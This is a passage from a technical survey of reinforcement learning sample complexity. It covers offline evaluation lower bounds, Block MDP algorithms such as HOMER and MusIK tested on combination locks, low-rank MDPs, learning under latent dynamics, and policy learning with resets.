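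Data from whole episodes is not enough if the features fit only the value function of the policy being evaluated. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, proved that evaluation can then take a number of episodes exponential in H, even with two actions and a concentrability of order H³. Evaluation is hard because some states get the same values as each other under every candidate function. In a large environment, the learner rarely sees a state twice, so it has to treat such states as one, and merging them can make the data's coverage of the policy exponentially worse. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a negative result for finding a policy when only Q* is realizable.

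| What the features fit | Data | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | transitions that cover all feature directions | exponential in H |
| Every policy | transitions with concentrability | grows with the number of states |
| Every policy | whole episodes with concentrability | polynomial |
| Only the evaluated policy | whole episodes with concentrability | exponential in H |
| Bellman completeness | transitions with concentrability | polynomial |

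### A test with trained networks

A trained network might produce much better features than these constructions. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested this in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) on six standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and making simulated robots walk or hop. For each task, they trained an agent online with DQN or TD3, a similar algorithm for continuous actions. They used the agent's final policy as the target to evaluate and the last hidden layer of its value network as the features. Because these features came from the same task, they should represent the target policy's values well.

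Each dataset contained one million samples from the target policy. To create distribution shift, the researchers added between half a million and two million samples from random behaviour, or one million from one of four weaker policies. They evaluated the target policy with backward regression (fitted Q-iteration) and with least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves for the weights directly. They chose the regularization that gave the smallest true error, which is impossible in a real offline problem.

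Adding data generally made the estimates worse. The table shows the typical error of the direct method on two tasks.

| Task | Average value | Target policy's data only | + 0.5 million random | + 1 million | + 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

Errors of this size might be tolerable, but backward regression sometimes failed completely. When it used data from the other policies, its error grew exponentially over the rounds of regression in some cases and exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 combinations of task and policy. The error was smaller than the difference in value between the target policy and the other policy in only 5 of the 24, and four of those were on one task, HalfCheetah.

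The experiment shows that regression can be unstable with realistic features. It does not show that the datasets lacked the necessary information, because at least 30% of the episodes came from the target policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling, which reweights episodes by how likely the target policy is to produce them, would have worked. They tested only policy evaluation, whereas many practical offline methods are used to find a new policy and keep it close to the one that collected the data, which limits the distribution shift.

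The theory published since 2021 makes the result less surprising. The polynomial guarantee for whole episodes requires features that fit every policy, and there is no reason to expect such features from a value network trained alongside one policy. If the features fit only the target policy, the lower bound of Jia and colleagues applies, and even complete episodes do not guarantee an accurate estimate.

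## Block MDPs: when images hide a small number of states

The results so far take the features as given. Another line of work instead makes an assumption about where the observations come from. A ten-by-ten camera can produce 2^100 pictures, but the building in the first robot example has only five rooms, and the room alone determines what each door does. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named this kind of environment a Block MDP. (Simon Du is also the first author of the paper with the binary tree.)

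### Latent states, images and decoders

A Block MDP has S latent states, which the agent never sees, and A actions. At each step h, the environment is in a latent state s_h and draws an observation x_h from the emission distribution q(· | s_h). The agent sees x_h and chooses an action a_h, and the environment moves to latent state s_{h+1} with probability T(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h).

The defining assumption is that no two latent states can produce the same observation. Formally, q(· | s) and q(· | s′) have disjoint supports whenever s and s′ differ. The observations therefore fall into S separate blocks, and a decoder φ* maps every observation to its latent state.

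The hall may look different by day and by night, but no image of the hall can also be an image of the yard. Two rooms that look exactly alike violate the assumption, unless the observation includes enough of the past to tell them apart. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives a Minecraft example in which the observation is the whole history of images. The assumption is strong, but Du and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford that efficient learning is impossible without it if rewards can depend arbitrarily on the latent state.

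An agent that knew φ* could replace each picture by its room and keep a table. Steier's rate for visible states, SAH³/ε², would then apply. The agent could also build ideal features from a vector with one entry for each pair of latent state and action, where the current pair's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If rewards depend only on the latent state and the action, these features have all-policy linearity. This holds even for a policy that treats two pictures of the same room differently, because the next picture depends only on the current room and the action.

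The agent does not know φ*, though. It has only a decoder class Φ, a set of candidate decoders that contains the right one, such as all the functions that a certain neural network can compute. The central result about Block MDPs is that the agent can find a policy within ε of the best using a number of episodes polynomial in

S, A, H, log|Φ| and 1/ε,

regardless of how many different images there are, even if there are infinitely many.

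The term log|Φ| measures how much the agent has to learn about the images. A network with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^(32 million) functions, so log|Φ| is at most about 22 million, however many images are possible. If Φ instead contained every way of sorting 2^100 images into five rooms, log|Φ| would be about 1.6 · 2^100. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a restricted class Φ, the agent's total loss must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of different observations.

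### Why the lower bounds do not apply

The binary tree with one rewarded leaf is a Block MDP. Each room is a latent state, and the decoder is trivial because the robot knows which room it is in. But a tree with H levels has 2^H − 1 rooms, so a guarantee polynomial in S is exponential in H. The leaking complete graph also has exponentially many latent states. The guarantee for Block MDPs is consistent with these lower bounds because it covers a different class of environments and its sample bound is also large wherever the lower bounds are.

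In a Block MDP, no two rooms of the tree can share a latent state. Two latent states per level, "on the route to the reward" and "off the route", are not enough, because the next picture may depend on the past only through the next latent state. In the tree, the room the robot sees next depends on which room it has just left, even off the route. This makes the tree harder than an environment where every wrong turn leads to the same few places. There, the robot can learn what those places look like and recognize a mistake as soon as it has made it. It can't do this in the tree, because every wrong turn leads somewhere new.

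A problem can also be hard because Φ is large. The offline example with a huge number of middle rooms is a Block MDP with only a few latent states, because all middle rooms in the secret subset behave alike and so do all the others. But the correct decoder depends on the subset, so Φ has to contain a decoder for every possible subset, and log|Φ| is proportional to the number of middle rooms.

### The circular problem

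The robot has to reach the dock to learn what it looks like, and it can't get there reliably unless it recognizes the hall and chooses the correct door. Misra and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty, because the agent needs a good decoder to collect the varied data required to learn one.

The earliest methods did not learn a decoder. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford studied block MDPs in 2016, before the model had that name. OLIVE, the elimination algorithm that Jiang and colleagues presented the same year, needs few samples in these environments because the Bellman rank is at most S, but no one can run it efficiently on large problems.

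Du and colleagues learned the decoder explicitly. Their algorithm, PCID, trains a regressor to predict the previous latent state and action from the current image, then clusters the images by these predictions. In their experiments, PCID needed exponentially fewer episodes than Q-learning with random exploration, even when Q-learning could see the latent states, so a perfect decoder is of little use to an agent that does not explore deliberately.

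It also matters what the encoder learns to predict. Misra and colleagues give examples in which several common training methods merge states that the agent needs to distinguish:

- An autoencoder compresses a picture and tries to reconstruct it. Suppose the observation is a string of bits, of which the first shows the latent state and the rest are coin flips. An autoencoder that can keep only one bit does just as well by keeping a coin flip, and strictly better if one latent state is more common than the other.
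- Another method predicts the last action from the pictures before and after it. Suppose the left door leads from the hall to room 3 and from the yard to room 4. To predict "left", it is enough to recognize that the new picture shows one of these two rooms, so the encoder can merge them. A policy with the goal of reaching the merged group can then go to room 3 every time, and the agent never explores room 4.
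- Bisimulation merges pictures that have the same rewards and lead to the same groups of pictures. Learning such groups can take a number of samples exponential in H.

These are worst cases for encoders used inside one kind of exploration algorithm, and the same methods may work well elsewhere.

### Real transitions and impostors

HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, solves the circular problem one step at a time. Suppose that for step h − 1 the agent already has a policy cover, a small set of policies that includes, for every latent state, one that reaches it with at least half the highest possible probability. The agent extends the cover to step h as follows:

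1. It picks a policy from the cover at random, plays it up to step h − 1, notes the picture x, takes a random action a, and notes the next picture x′. It repeats this many times.
2. It keeps half of these transitions as they are. In the other half, it replaces x′ with the next picture from a different episode, which makes them "impostors".
3. It trains a predictor to tell real transitions from impostors. The predictor can use x′ only through an encoder with N possible outputs, so it has to sort the next pictures into at most N groups.
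4. For each group, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for seeing a picture from that group at step h, and trains a policy to earn it. These N policies form the cover for step h.

When the agent has covers for all steps, it uses them to collect data about the real reward and trains a final policy. The covers do not depend on the reward, so they also work for any other task in the same environment.

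The third step works because of what an ideal predictor would calculate. If ρ(s′) is the share of next pictures in the data that come from latent state s′, the probability that a transition is real is

T(s′ | s, a) / ( T(s′ | s, a) + ρ(s′) ).

The probability q(x′ | s′) of the picture is the same for real transitions and impostors, so it cancels. Lighting and camera noise therefore do not help the predictor if they are drawn afresh at every step.

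Misra and colleagues call two pictures backward kinematically inseparable if they always get the same prediction, whatever came before them. They prove that changing the policy then multiplies the probabilities of both pictures by the same factor. One policy can therefore reach both as often as possible, so merging them does not hide any state from exploration.

In the fourth step, HOMER trains each policy backward from step h − 1 to step 1. At each step, it uses that step's cover to reach a wide range of situations, tries a random action, and then follows the policies it has already trained for later steps. It cannot just add an action to an existing policy, because the best route to a distant room may not begin with the best route to any nearer room. Suppose one door leads to room X with probability 0.6, another leads to room Y with probability 0.6, and both otherwise lead to a dead end.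 A third door leads to X or Y with equal probability. If the exit can be reached from either room, the third door is the best choice, even though it is not the best way to reach X or Y.

### A lock with 20 steps

The standard test for these algorithms is a harder version of the combination lock. In a version with two actions and H = 20, each step has an east room, a west room and a dead end, and the robot starts in the east or west room at random. The east and west rooms each have one right door and one wrong door, and the door that is right in one room is wrong in the other. Which door is right varies from step to step. The right door leads to the next step's east or west room with equal probability. The wrong door leads to the next step's dead end, and every door in a dead end leads to the next dead end. The right door at step 20 gives a reward of 1.

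A robot that picks doors at random chooses correctly 20 times in a row in one of every 1,048,576 episodes on average. The rooms vary from episode to episode, so memorizing a sequence of doors does not help and the robot has to look at the pictures.

Now suppose HOMER has reached some step in the middle with a cover of two policies, one that always takes the right door and one that goes to the dead end. Half of its episodes arrive in the dead end, a quarter in the east room and a quarter in the west room. After a random door, 1/8 of the next pictures show the east room, 1/8 the west room and 3/4 the dead end. The ideal predictor then gives these probabilities that a transition is real:

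| Room and door | Next picture: east | Next picture: west | Next picture: dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| East or west, right door | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| East or west, wrong door | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Dead end, either door | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The columns for east and west are identical, so the encoder can put both rooms into one group. This does no harm because the robot's policy for reaching "east or west" chooses doors based on the picture itself, not the group. The policy can learn to take different doors in the two rooms.

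If the robot could see which room it was in, ten episodes per step, or 200 in total, would open the lock with a probability of at least 96%. Each arrival in a room reveals which of its doors is right, and the chance that all ten episodes at a step end up in the same room is about 0.2%. If the robot sees only pictures, it also needs enough examples to train the predictor and the policies. The following table assumes 1,000 episodes per step and that the robot reuses its policies from earlier steps, which is possible in this lock.

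| Steps H | Random play, 2^H | Step by step, 1,000 · H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20,000 |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 40,000 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 100,000 |

### Experiments with the lock

Misra and colleagues tested HOMER on locks with ten actions and up to 100 steps. At 100 steps, random play succeeds with probability 10^−100. Entering the dead end gives a reward of 0.1 half the time, so an agent that follows its early rewards learns to go there. The observations are vectors of up to 128 numbers that encode the room and the step, with random noise added and the coordinates mixed by a fixed rotation. Because of the noise, two rooms can occasionally produce the same vector, which makes the test slightly harder than a true Block MDP.

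The researchers gave each algorithm up to 10 million episodes to reach half of the optimal reward.

| Algorithm | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|
| PCID | none |
| PPO and A2C, another standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm | 3 steps |
| PPO and A2C with a bonus for unfamiliar observations | 25 steps |
| HOMER | 100 steps |

PCID's guarantee requires any two latent states at the same step to differ in which states and actions typically precede them. PCID failed because the same states and actions typically precede both good rooms, so it merges them. HOMER's encoder may merge them too, but PCID chooses actions by group rather than by picture, so it has to take the same action in both rooms.

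The exploration bonus comes from random network distillation, which rewards the agent for observations that a trained network still predicts badly. It helped considerably, but agents using it still failed on locks with 50 and 100 steps. HOMER visited the late steps almost as often as the early ones, and its only mistake in reconstructing the 100-step lock was to merge two rooms.

The lock suits HOMER well. It has only three latent states per step, each state has a policy that reaches it with probability at least 1/2, and linear functions of the observation suffice for both the encoder and the policies. HOMER also used a shortcut that first tries to extend an existing policy by one action, which works in the lock but not in every Block MDP. The experiment shows that step-by-step exploration can succeed where standard methods fail by a wide margin, but it gives little evidence about how HOMER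 would perform on camera images.

### States that are hard to reach

HOMER's guarantee depends on η, the highest probability with which any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach latent state. If η is one in a million, the agent may never see that state while it builds the cover, and then the later covers will also miss any states that can be reached only through it. The bound on the number of episodes grows as 1/η³ and becomes infinite if some state is unreachable.

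*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) removed this condition with BRIEE, an algorithm that learns about all steps at once. BRIEE searches for a function of the next picture that some candidate features can predict well with linear weights but its current features cannot. It then chooses new features that can predict all the functions found so far, and repeats. With these features, it chooses actions much as LSVI-UCB does, using a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries an action more often in the same group of pictures. BRIEE uses the real reward from the start, so it need not explore parts of the environment that cannot contain a good policy. But the search makes the number of episodes it needs grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

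Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, achieved 1/ε² without a condition on η by returning to the step-by-step approach. Their algorithm, MusIK, predicts the robot's own action from the current picture and a picture several steps later. If the robot chose the action at random, then for a later state s′,

P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) / (sum of P(s′ | s, a′) over all actions a′).

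The denominator is the same for all actions, so the action the robot most probably took, given that it ended up in s′, is also the best action for getting there. In the lock, a robot that is in a good room now and in another good room three steps later must have taken the right door. MusIK also predicts which of its policies the robot followed in between, because it has no other way of knowing which policy leads to which latent state.

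The proof does not require every state to be easy to reach. If no policy reaches a state with probability above ε, and the total reward is at most 1, what happens after that state can change a policy's value by at most ε. MusIK can therefore ignore such states and cover only the rest. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) later simplified HOMER and also removed its condition on η, as part of a study of computational requirements.

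| Algorithm | Episodes, without constants and logarithmic factors | Requires η > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | A²H³S³·log\|Φ\| / ε² | no |
| HOMER | AHS⁶(S²A³ + log\|Φ\|) / min(ε², η³) | yes |
| BRIEE | A¹⁴H⁹S⁸·log\|Φ\| / ε⁴ | no |
| MusIK | A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + log\|Φ\|) / ε² | no |

These bounds are far too large to predict how many episodes are needed in practice. The 20-step lock with two actions has about 60 latent states if we count each step separately. MusIK's bound for it is about 10^29/ε² episodes, while random play needs about a million. For this family of locks, the bound falls below 2^H only at around 150 steps. Mhammedi and colleagues call the dependence on S, A and H loose, and experiments support this. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, BRIEE, solved the ten-action lock with up to 100 steps and consistently needed fewer episodes than HOMER. MusIK needed almost three times fewer episodes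 than either at 100 steps, although it did about equally well on short locks. However, Mhammedi and colleagues took the BRIEE and HOMER numbers from the BRIEE paper instead of rerunning the algorithms, and their implementation of MusIK relied on the lock's policies being extendable step by step.

### When the images do not fall into blocks

In a low-rank MDP, the probability of the next observation has the form

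T(x′ | x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), μ(x′)⟩,

where φ and μ are both unknown and have d dimensions. If the learner knew φ and rewards were linear in it, this would be a linear MDP. Every Block MDP is a low-rank MDP with d = S. The entries of φ(x, a) are the probabilities of the next latent states, and μ(x′) contains the probability of x′ under its own latent state and zeros elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues instead use the longer vector with one entry per pair of latent state and action, so their d is SA.

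*FLAMBE*, by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, shows that some low-rank MDPs with d = 2 have no useful description as a Block MDP. For example, suppose the next picture comes from one of two collections, and the probability of the first collection is slightly different for each current picture. Two numbers describe the transition from each picture, but a Block MDP would need a separate latent state for every picture because no two pictures have the same transition probabilities.

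The FLAMBE algorithm learns a model of the transitions by maximum likelihood and plans policies that visit all directions of the learned features. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, A, H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The agent can then plan for any reward function without collecting more data. The candidates must include μ as well as φ, so the learner needs models that can assign probabilities to whole images, which is much more than a decoder has to do.

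*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists how the bounds have improved since. Each upper bound in the table also contains a factor for the logarithm of the class size.

| Algorithm | Samples | Must also model μ |
|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE (2020) | H²²d⁷A⁹ / ε¹⁰ | yes |
| Rep-UCB (2021) | H⁷d⁴A² / ε² | yes |
| SpanRL (2023) | H⁶d⁹A⁴ / ε² | no |
| RAFFLE (2023) | H⁵d⁴A² / ε² | yes |
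| Opt-AC, by Huang and colleagues (2026) | H⁵d³A² / ε² | yes |
| Lower bound (2023) | HdA / ε² | |

All these expressions contain A, which does not appear in the bound d³H⁴/ε² for linear MDPs with known features. The lower bound shows that some dependence on A is unavoidable. Suppose a room has A buttons and one of them opens the exit. Two-dimensional features are enough, with φ = (1, 0) for the correct button and (0, 1) for all the others. An agent that knows φ can identify the correct button without pressing any. An agent that has to learn φ has A candidates, one for each button, so log|Φ| is only log A, but in the worst case it still has to try nearly all the buttons. It can't use φ to generalize from one action to another because it doesn't yet know how the actions are related.

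It is unknown whether the number of samples must grow faster than A. The existing algorithms collect data by choosing actions uniformly at random, so each action appears in only one of every A samples. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add safety constraints to the problem in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*. They trace the factor A^(3/2) in their bound to this random choice of actions and note that no matching lower bound is known. For d = 10, A = 10 and H = 20, the best upper bound in the table is about 3 × 10^11/ε², before the factor for the size of the class, and the lower bound is 2,000/ε². Even the lower bound becomes large when each action combines many choices. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million actions, which raises the lower bound to 2 × 10^9/ε².

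## Images over larger hidden state spaces, and learning without a set of decoders

The guarantees for Block MDPs are useful only if there are few latent states, and many tasks have too many to list in a table. The hidden state of a robot arm among ten objects includes the position and velocity of every object. If the robot could observe these values directly, it might still learn quickly under some other condition, such as low Bellman rank. In *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) ask whether a problem that is easy when the agent sees the state stays easy when it sees only images.

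Suppose again that no two latent states can produce the same image, but that the number of latent states is no longer limited. Let M be a class of possible hidden environments, and let comp(M) be a number of episodes that is enough to learn any of them when the states are visible. The class is statistically modular if, for every decoder class Φ, the number of episodes needed to learn from images is polynomial in comp(M) and log|Φ|. The first quantity reflects the difficulty of learning to act on states, and the second the difficulty of learning to recognize them. The algorithms for Block MDPs show that environments with few latent states are statistically modular.

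### A thousand buildings with shifted signs

Most other classes are not statistically modular. For a counterexample, suppose a site has N = 1,024 buildings, numbered from 0 to 1,023. Each building is a binary tree in which ten choices of door lead to one of 1,024 bottom rooms, numbered the same way. Every episode starts at the entrance of a random building, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the room whose number matches the building's. The robot has a complete map and knows this rule, so it would need no training if it could see which building it was in. Therefore, comp(M) is zero.

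But the robot sees only the sign on the building. Every sign shows the building's number plus a fixed, unknown shift, wrapping around to 0 after 1,023. If the shift is 300, the sign on building 212 shows 512. The decoder class contains one decoder for each possible shift, so log|Φ| is only about 7.

A robot that reads 512 and goes to room 100 gets the reward only if the shift is 412. If it gets nothing, it has ruled out 412 and no other shift. The signs give no information about the shift, because all of them are equally likely whatever the shift is. The robot is therefore back in the guessing game of the binary tree, with 1,024 numbers to choose from. It also can't use one policy that works well for many shifts. Any policy's success rates under the 1,024 shifts add up to at most 1, so it can succeed more than half the time for only one of them. In the worst case, the robot needs about 920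 episodes to have a 0.9 probability of finding a policy that succeeds more than half the time under the actual shift.

For general N, Amortila and colleagues prove a lower bound of Ω(N/log N) episodes. It is weaker than the direct count by a logarithmic factor because they derive it from the decision-estimation coefficient, which applies to any class of environments. Since log|Φ| is log N, either count is exponential in log|Φ|. In terms of all the quantities involved, the worst case requires at least about

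min{ √S, 2^Ω(H)/H, |Φ|/log|Φ| }

episodes. The site has about 2.1 million latent states, so the result is consistent with the guarantees for Block MDPs, which are polynomial in S.

Neither half of the problem is hard by itself. The robot knows the hidden environment completely, and a supervised learner could identify the decoder from a single labelled example, such as a photo of the sign 512 with the label "building 212". But the robot gets no labels. Its only evidence about the decoder is the reward, which it hardly ever earns without the right decoder.

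### Which kinds of structure survive

Amortila and colleagues use this construction and a one-step variant to sort the standard conditions from reinforcement learning theory. In the table, "yes" means that learning is still sample-efficient when the condition holds for the hidden states and the agent sees only images.

| Condition on the hidden environment | Enough with images? |
|---|---|
| Few states | yes |
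| One step, with a list of candidate reward functions | yes |
| Low-rank transitions | yes |
| Fully known and deterministic | yes |
| State distributions of all policies linear in d features | yes |
| Low pushforward coverability, with a list of candidate models | yes |
| Linear MDP with known features | only if the cost may grow with the number of actions |
| Fully known but random | no |
| Low Bellman rank | no |
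| Bellman completeness and low eluder dimension | no |
| Linear Q* and linear V* | no |
| Few groups of states with equal Q* | no |
| Transition probabilities that are an unknown mixture of d known functions | no |
| Low coverability for the candidate models' optimal policies only | no |
| Low coverability for all policies, with a list of candidate models | open |
| Few groups of states under bisimulation | open |
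| State-action distributions of all policies linear in d features | open, but yes if the cost may grow with the number of actions |

Conditions on values fail because the agent can't use them until it has a good decoder, and they are too weak to help it learn one. For example, Q* in the buildings is always 0 or 1, so we can sort all 2.1 million states into four groups by which of the two doors, if any, still lead to the reward. A robot that could see these groups could just choose a door with value 1. But a robot that sees signs can't tell which group it is in without knowing the shift.

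The Bellman rank also reflects this failure. If the robot sees the buildings' real numbers, it has only one candidate for Q*, so the matrix of Bellman errors has rank 1. If it sees signs instead, it has one candidate for each shift. Each wrong candidate predicts a reward in a room that only its own policy reaches, so the rank at the last step is 1,023.

Conditions on transitions do better, but not always. In the buildings example, even complete knowledge of the transitions is not enough. It would be enough if nothing were random, because a robot that always started in the same building could follow one fixed sequence of doors without looking at the sign.

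The entry for linear MDPs comes from the one-step variant, where each building has 1,024 doors and the robot chooses only once. With signs, the robot in effect no longer knows the features, so the number of samples it needs grows with the number of doors, as in a low-rank MDP.

### Transitions that do not concentrate too sharply

The most general positive result in the table uses pushforward coverability. For the hidden environment, it is

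C_push = max over steps of min over distributions μ of the max over s, a and s′ of P(s′ | s, a)/μ(s′).

A small value means that one fixed distribution μ represents the next state reasonably well, whatever the current state and action are. No action in any state makes a next state more than C_push times as likely as it is under μ. Amortila and colleagues show that the same number can be calculated, for each step, as

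sum over next states s′ of the max over s and a of P(s′ | s, a).

In the combination lock with east and west rooms, the largest probability of entering is 1/2 for the next east room, 1/2 for the next west room, and 1 for the dead end, so C_push is 2 however long the lock is. In general, C_push is at most the number of latent states, and at most d in a low-rank MDP. In the 1,024 buildings, each of the 1,024² bottom rooms can be reached with certainty by taking the right door in the room above it, so C_push is about a million.

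This sum stays the same when images replace states. The probability of a particular next image is the probability of its latent state times the probability that this state produces the image, and for each latent state, the probabilities of its images add up to 1. The Bellman rank, by contrast, can rise from 1 to 1,023.

If C_push is small, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in C_push, A, H, 1/ε, log|Φ| and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. There is also a factor of log log S, which Amortila and colleagues think is unnecessary. The proof is difficult because the known algorithms need a Bellman-complete class of value functions, and the learner can't simply build one from its decoders and models. A wrong decoder's predictions for the next step depend on how often it assigns images of one state to another, and the learner doesn't know these error rates.

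The solution uses random projections, as the lower bound for nearly correct features did. For each state and action, the learner takes the list of transition probabilities, rescales it, multiplies the entries by random signs and adds them up. Repeating this d times gives d features. With d of order C_push/ε times a logarithm, some linear function of these features is close to the expected next value on average under μ. This works for every value function in a limited set, even if the learner doesn't know the set, so the features cover every way a decoder might be wrong.

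Ordinary coverability is a weaker requirement, because it depends only on how likely a policy is to reach a state from the start of the episode. Suppose the robot begins in front of one of a million street scenes at random, and each scene leads to its own next scene whatever the robot does. If the robot has two actions, coverability is only 2, because no policy can make any scene more likely. But C_push is a million, because the current scene determines the next one. Exogenous noise, such as passing cars, can make C_push large in the same way. C_push stays small if the noise is only weakly correlated over time, but Amortila and colleagues list the general case as an open problem.

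They also leave open whether low coverability for all policies is enough. The buildings example does not settle this, because 920 episodes is well within a bound polynomial in its coverability. That coverability is about 2,000, since a policy can choose the room but not the building.

### Learning the state after the episode

The difficulty disappears if someone tells the agent after each training episode which latent states it passed through. This is called hindsight observability, and it is often possible when a robot trains in a simulation and later works with only a camera. The robot must still choose its actions from images during the episode. In the buildings, one episode is then enough to learn the shift, because a single pair of sign and number determines it.

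Amortila and colleagues turn this into a general method, O2L (observable-to-latent), which works with any learning algorithm designed for visible states. In each of T rounds, O2L picks a decoder that fits the states revealed so far. It then runs the algorithm from scratch for K episodes, treating the decoded images as the real states. If the decoder makes no mistakes in these episodes, the algorithm learns exactly as it would with visible states.

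A classical weighting scheme for choosing the decoder keeps the expected number of mistakes, counting one sampled episode per round, to order H·log|Φ| however many rounds there are. Over many rounds, mistakes therefore become rare. The expected loss of the final policy is at most of order

(loss of the algorithm after K episodes with visible states) + K·H·log|Φ|/T.

If the first term falls as 1/√K, as it does for many standard algorithms, the method needs on the order of H·log|Φ|/ε⁵ episodes. Every class in the table is then learnable from images, so the lower bound for the buildings comes from the missing labels and not from the complexity of the images. Amortila and colleagues ask whether weaker feedback would also be enough.

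### Predicting decoded states

Without labels, a common approach is self-prediction. The learner trains a decoder together with a model of the hidden environment, so that the model can predict the next decoded state from the current one. Used alone, this objective can be met by a useless decoder that gives every image the same label, because the next label is then perfectly predictable. In the combination lock, such a decoder also predicts every reward correctly until the robot first opens the lock, which can take exponentially long.

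Amortila and colleagues add a preference for models that predict a high reward. In the lock, the one-label model predicts no reward, so the robot prefers models that predict a reward for going through particular doors. It can test those predictions by going through the doors. With this change, O2L again works with any algorithm for visible states, provided that the environment has low coverability and the learner has three classes: decoders, models of the hidden environment, and models that describe what each hidden environment would look like through each wrong decoder. Block MDPs always have a suitable third class. The logarithm of its size is of order HS², because a table with S² entries per step can describe any decoder's mistakes.

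This result partially answers the open question about coverability, but the algorithm may require a very large number of episodes. If its loss falls as 1/√K, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε¹⁴, which is a factor of 10¹⁴ for ε = 0.1. It is also unclear whether the objective can be optimized efficiently, because searching for models that predict high rewards may be intractable. The result supports self-prediction as a training method, but it does not cover the versions in common use, which rely on other tricks to avoid the useless solution.

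### A class of policies instead of decoders

Everything so far assumes that the learner has a decoder class that contains the right decoder. In agnostic policy learning, the learner has only a class Π of policies, such as those a given neural network can represent. It must find a policy nearly as good as the best in Π, even if no policy in Π is optimal. The same situation is normal in supervised learning.

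Li uses the spanning capacity of Π to characterize how many samples a learner with a simulator needs in the worst case over all environments. The spanning capacity is the largest coverability that the policies in Π can have in any environment with the same states, actions and horizon. For the class of all fixed action sequences it is A^H, so the worst case requires a number of samples exponential in H. But a particular environment can have low coverability even if the spanning capacity of the class is large, and an algorithm might need few samples there.

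Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can exploit this in general. Their environment is a combination lock with two actions that opens to a secret sequence of length H. Each step has only two hidden states, a good one and a dead end, so this is a small Block MDP with coverability 2. The class Π contains the 2^H fixed action sequences, and for H = 20 the natural logarithm of its size is about 14.

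At each step, the good room has 2^H possible images and the bad room has 2^(2H). For H = 20, that is about a million and about a trillion. The robot almost never sees the same image twice, and without a decoder class it can't recognize that two images show the same room, so it doesn't notice when it has made a wrong turn. A simulator lets it start from any image, but only about one image in a million shows the good room. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from Π needs 2^Ω(H) samples to get within 1/8 of the best.

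HOMER opened 100-step locks because it had a suitable class of encoders. A decoder class for this lock would need a decoder for every possible set of a million good images among a trillion, so log|Φ| would be about 15 million for each step. The lower bound is therefore consistent with the guarantees for Block MDPs, and it shows that a short list of good policies can't replace a short list of decoders. SimGolf's guarantee doesn't help here either, because any class of value functions that is sure to contain Q* for this lock is enormous.

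### Starting from a good distribution

If the agent can't reach informative states by itself, one could start it there. In the μ-reset model, each episode can begin at a chosen step h, in a state drawn from a fixed distribution μ_h. If μ satisfies concentrability with a constant C, a method from 2003 called Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) can learn with polynomially many samples. It works backward from the last step. For each step h, it chooses the rule that earns the most reward when the agent starts from μ_h and then follows the rules already chosen for later steps.

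PSDP also needs policy completeness. For any policy in Π and any step, Π must contain a rule that picks the best action in every state at that step, assuming the policy is followed afterwards. Neural networks of a fixed size need not have this property. Without it, PSDP can fail after only two steps, even if Π contains an optimal policy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that without completeness, no algorithm can succeed in general. They add a twin of each good room to the lock. The robot can't reach the twins from the start, but a reset can put it in one. Actions have the same effects in a twin as in its good room, except that the rewards at the last step are swapped. Bad rooms now give a reward of 0 or 1 at random. A reset puts the robot in the good room a quarter of the time, in its twin a quarter of the time and in the bad room half the time.

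| Actions after the reset | From the good room | From the twin | From the bad room | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the last one wrong | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| An earlier one wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every sequence earns the same reward on average, so the robot learns nothing about the secret sequence from the resets. It has to guess that sequence from the real start, which takes 2^Ω(H) samples even though C is only 6.

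In this example, Π doesn't contain an optimal policy, because the best last action in a twin is the opposite of the best one in the good room, and a fixed sequence takes the same last action in both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether resets would be enough if Π did contain an optimal policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) shows that they would not, again using a Block MDP. The horizon is divided into several blocks, and the optimal policy enters the same secret key of L actions in each. In a real room, finishing the key earns the block's reward. In a decoy room, a wrong action immediately earns the next block's reward, while finishing the key leads to a real room at the start of the next block, where the robot must enter the entire key to earn the same amount.

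If a reset places the robot near the end of a block, the robot can easily guess the last few actions. But a correct guess helps only in the real rooms. In the decoy rooms, the robot loses a certain reward by guessing correctly unless it also knows the rest of the key. The optimal policy loses nothing in either case, so the fixed sequence is optimal everywhere and Π contains it. Finding the key from the real start still takes 2^Ω(L) episodes.

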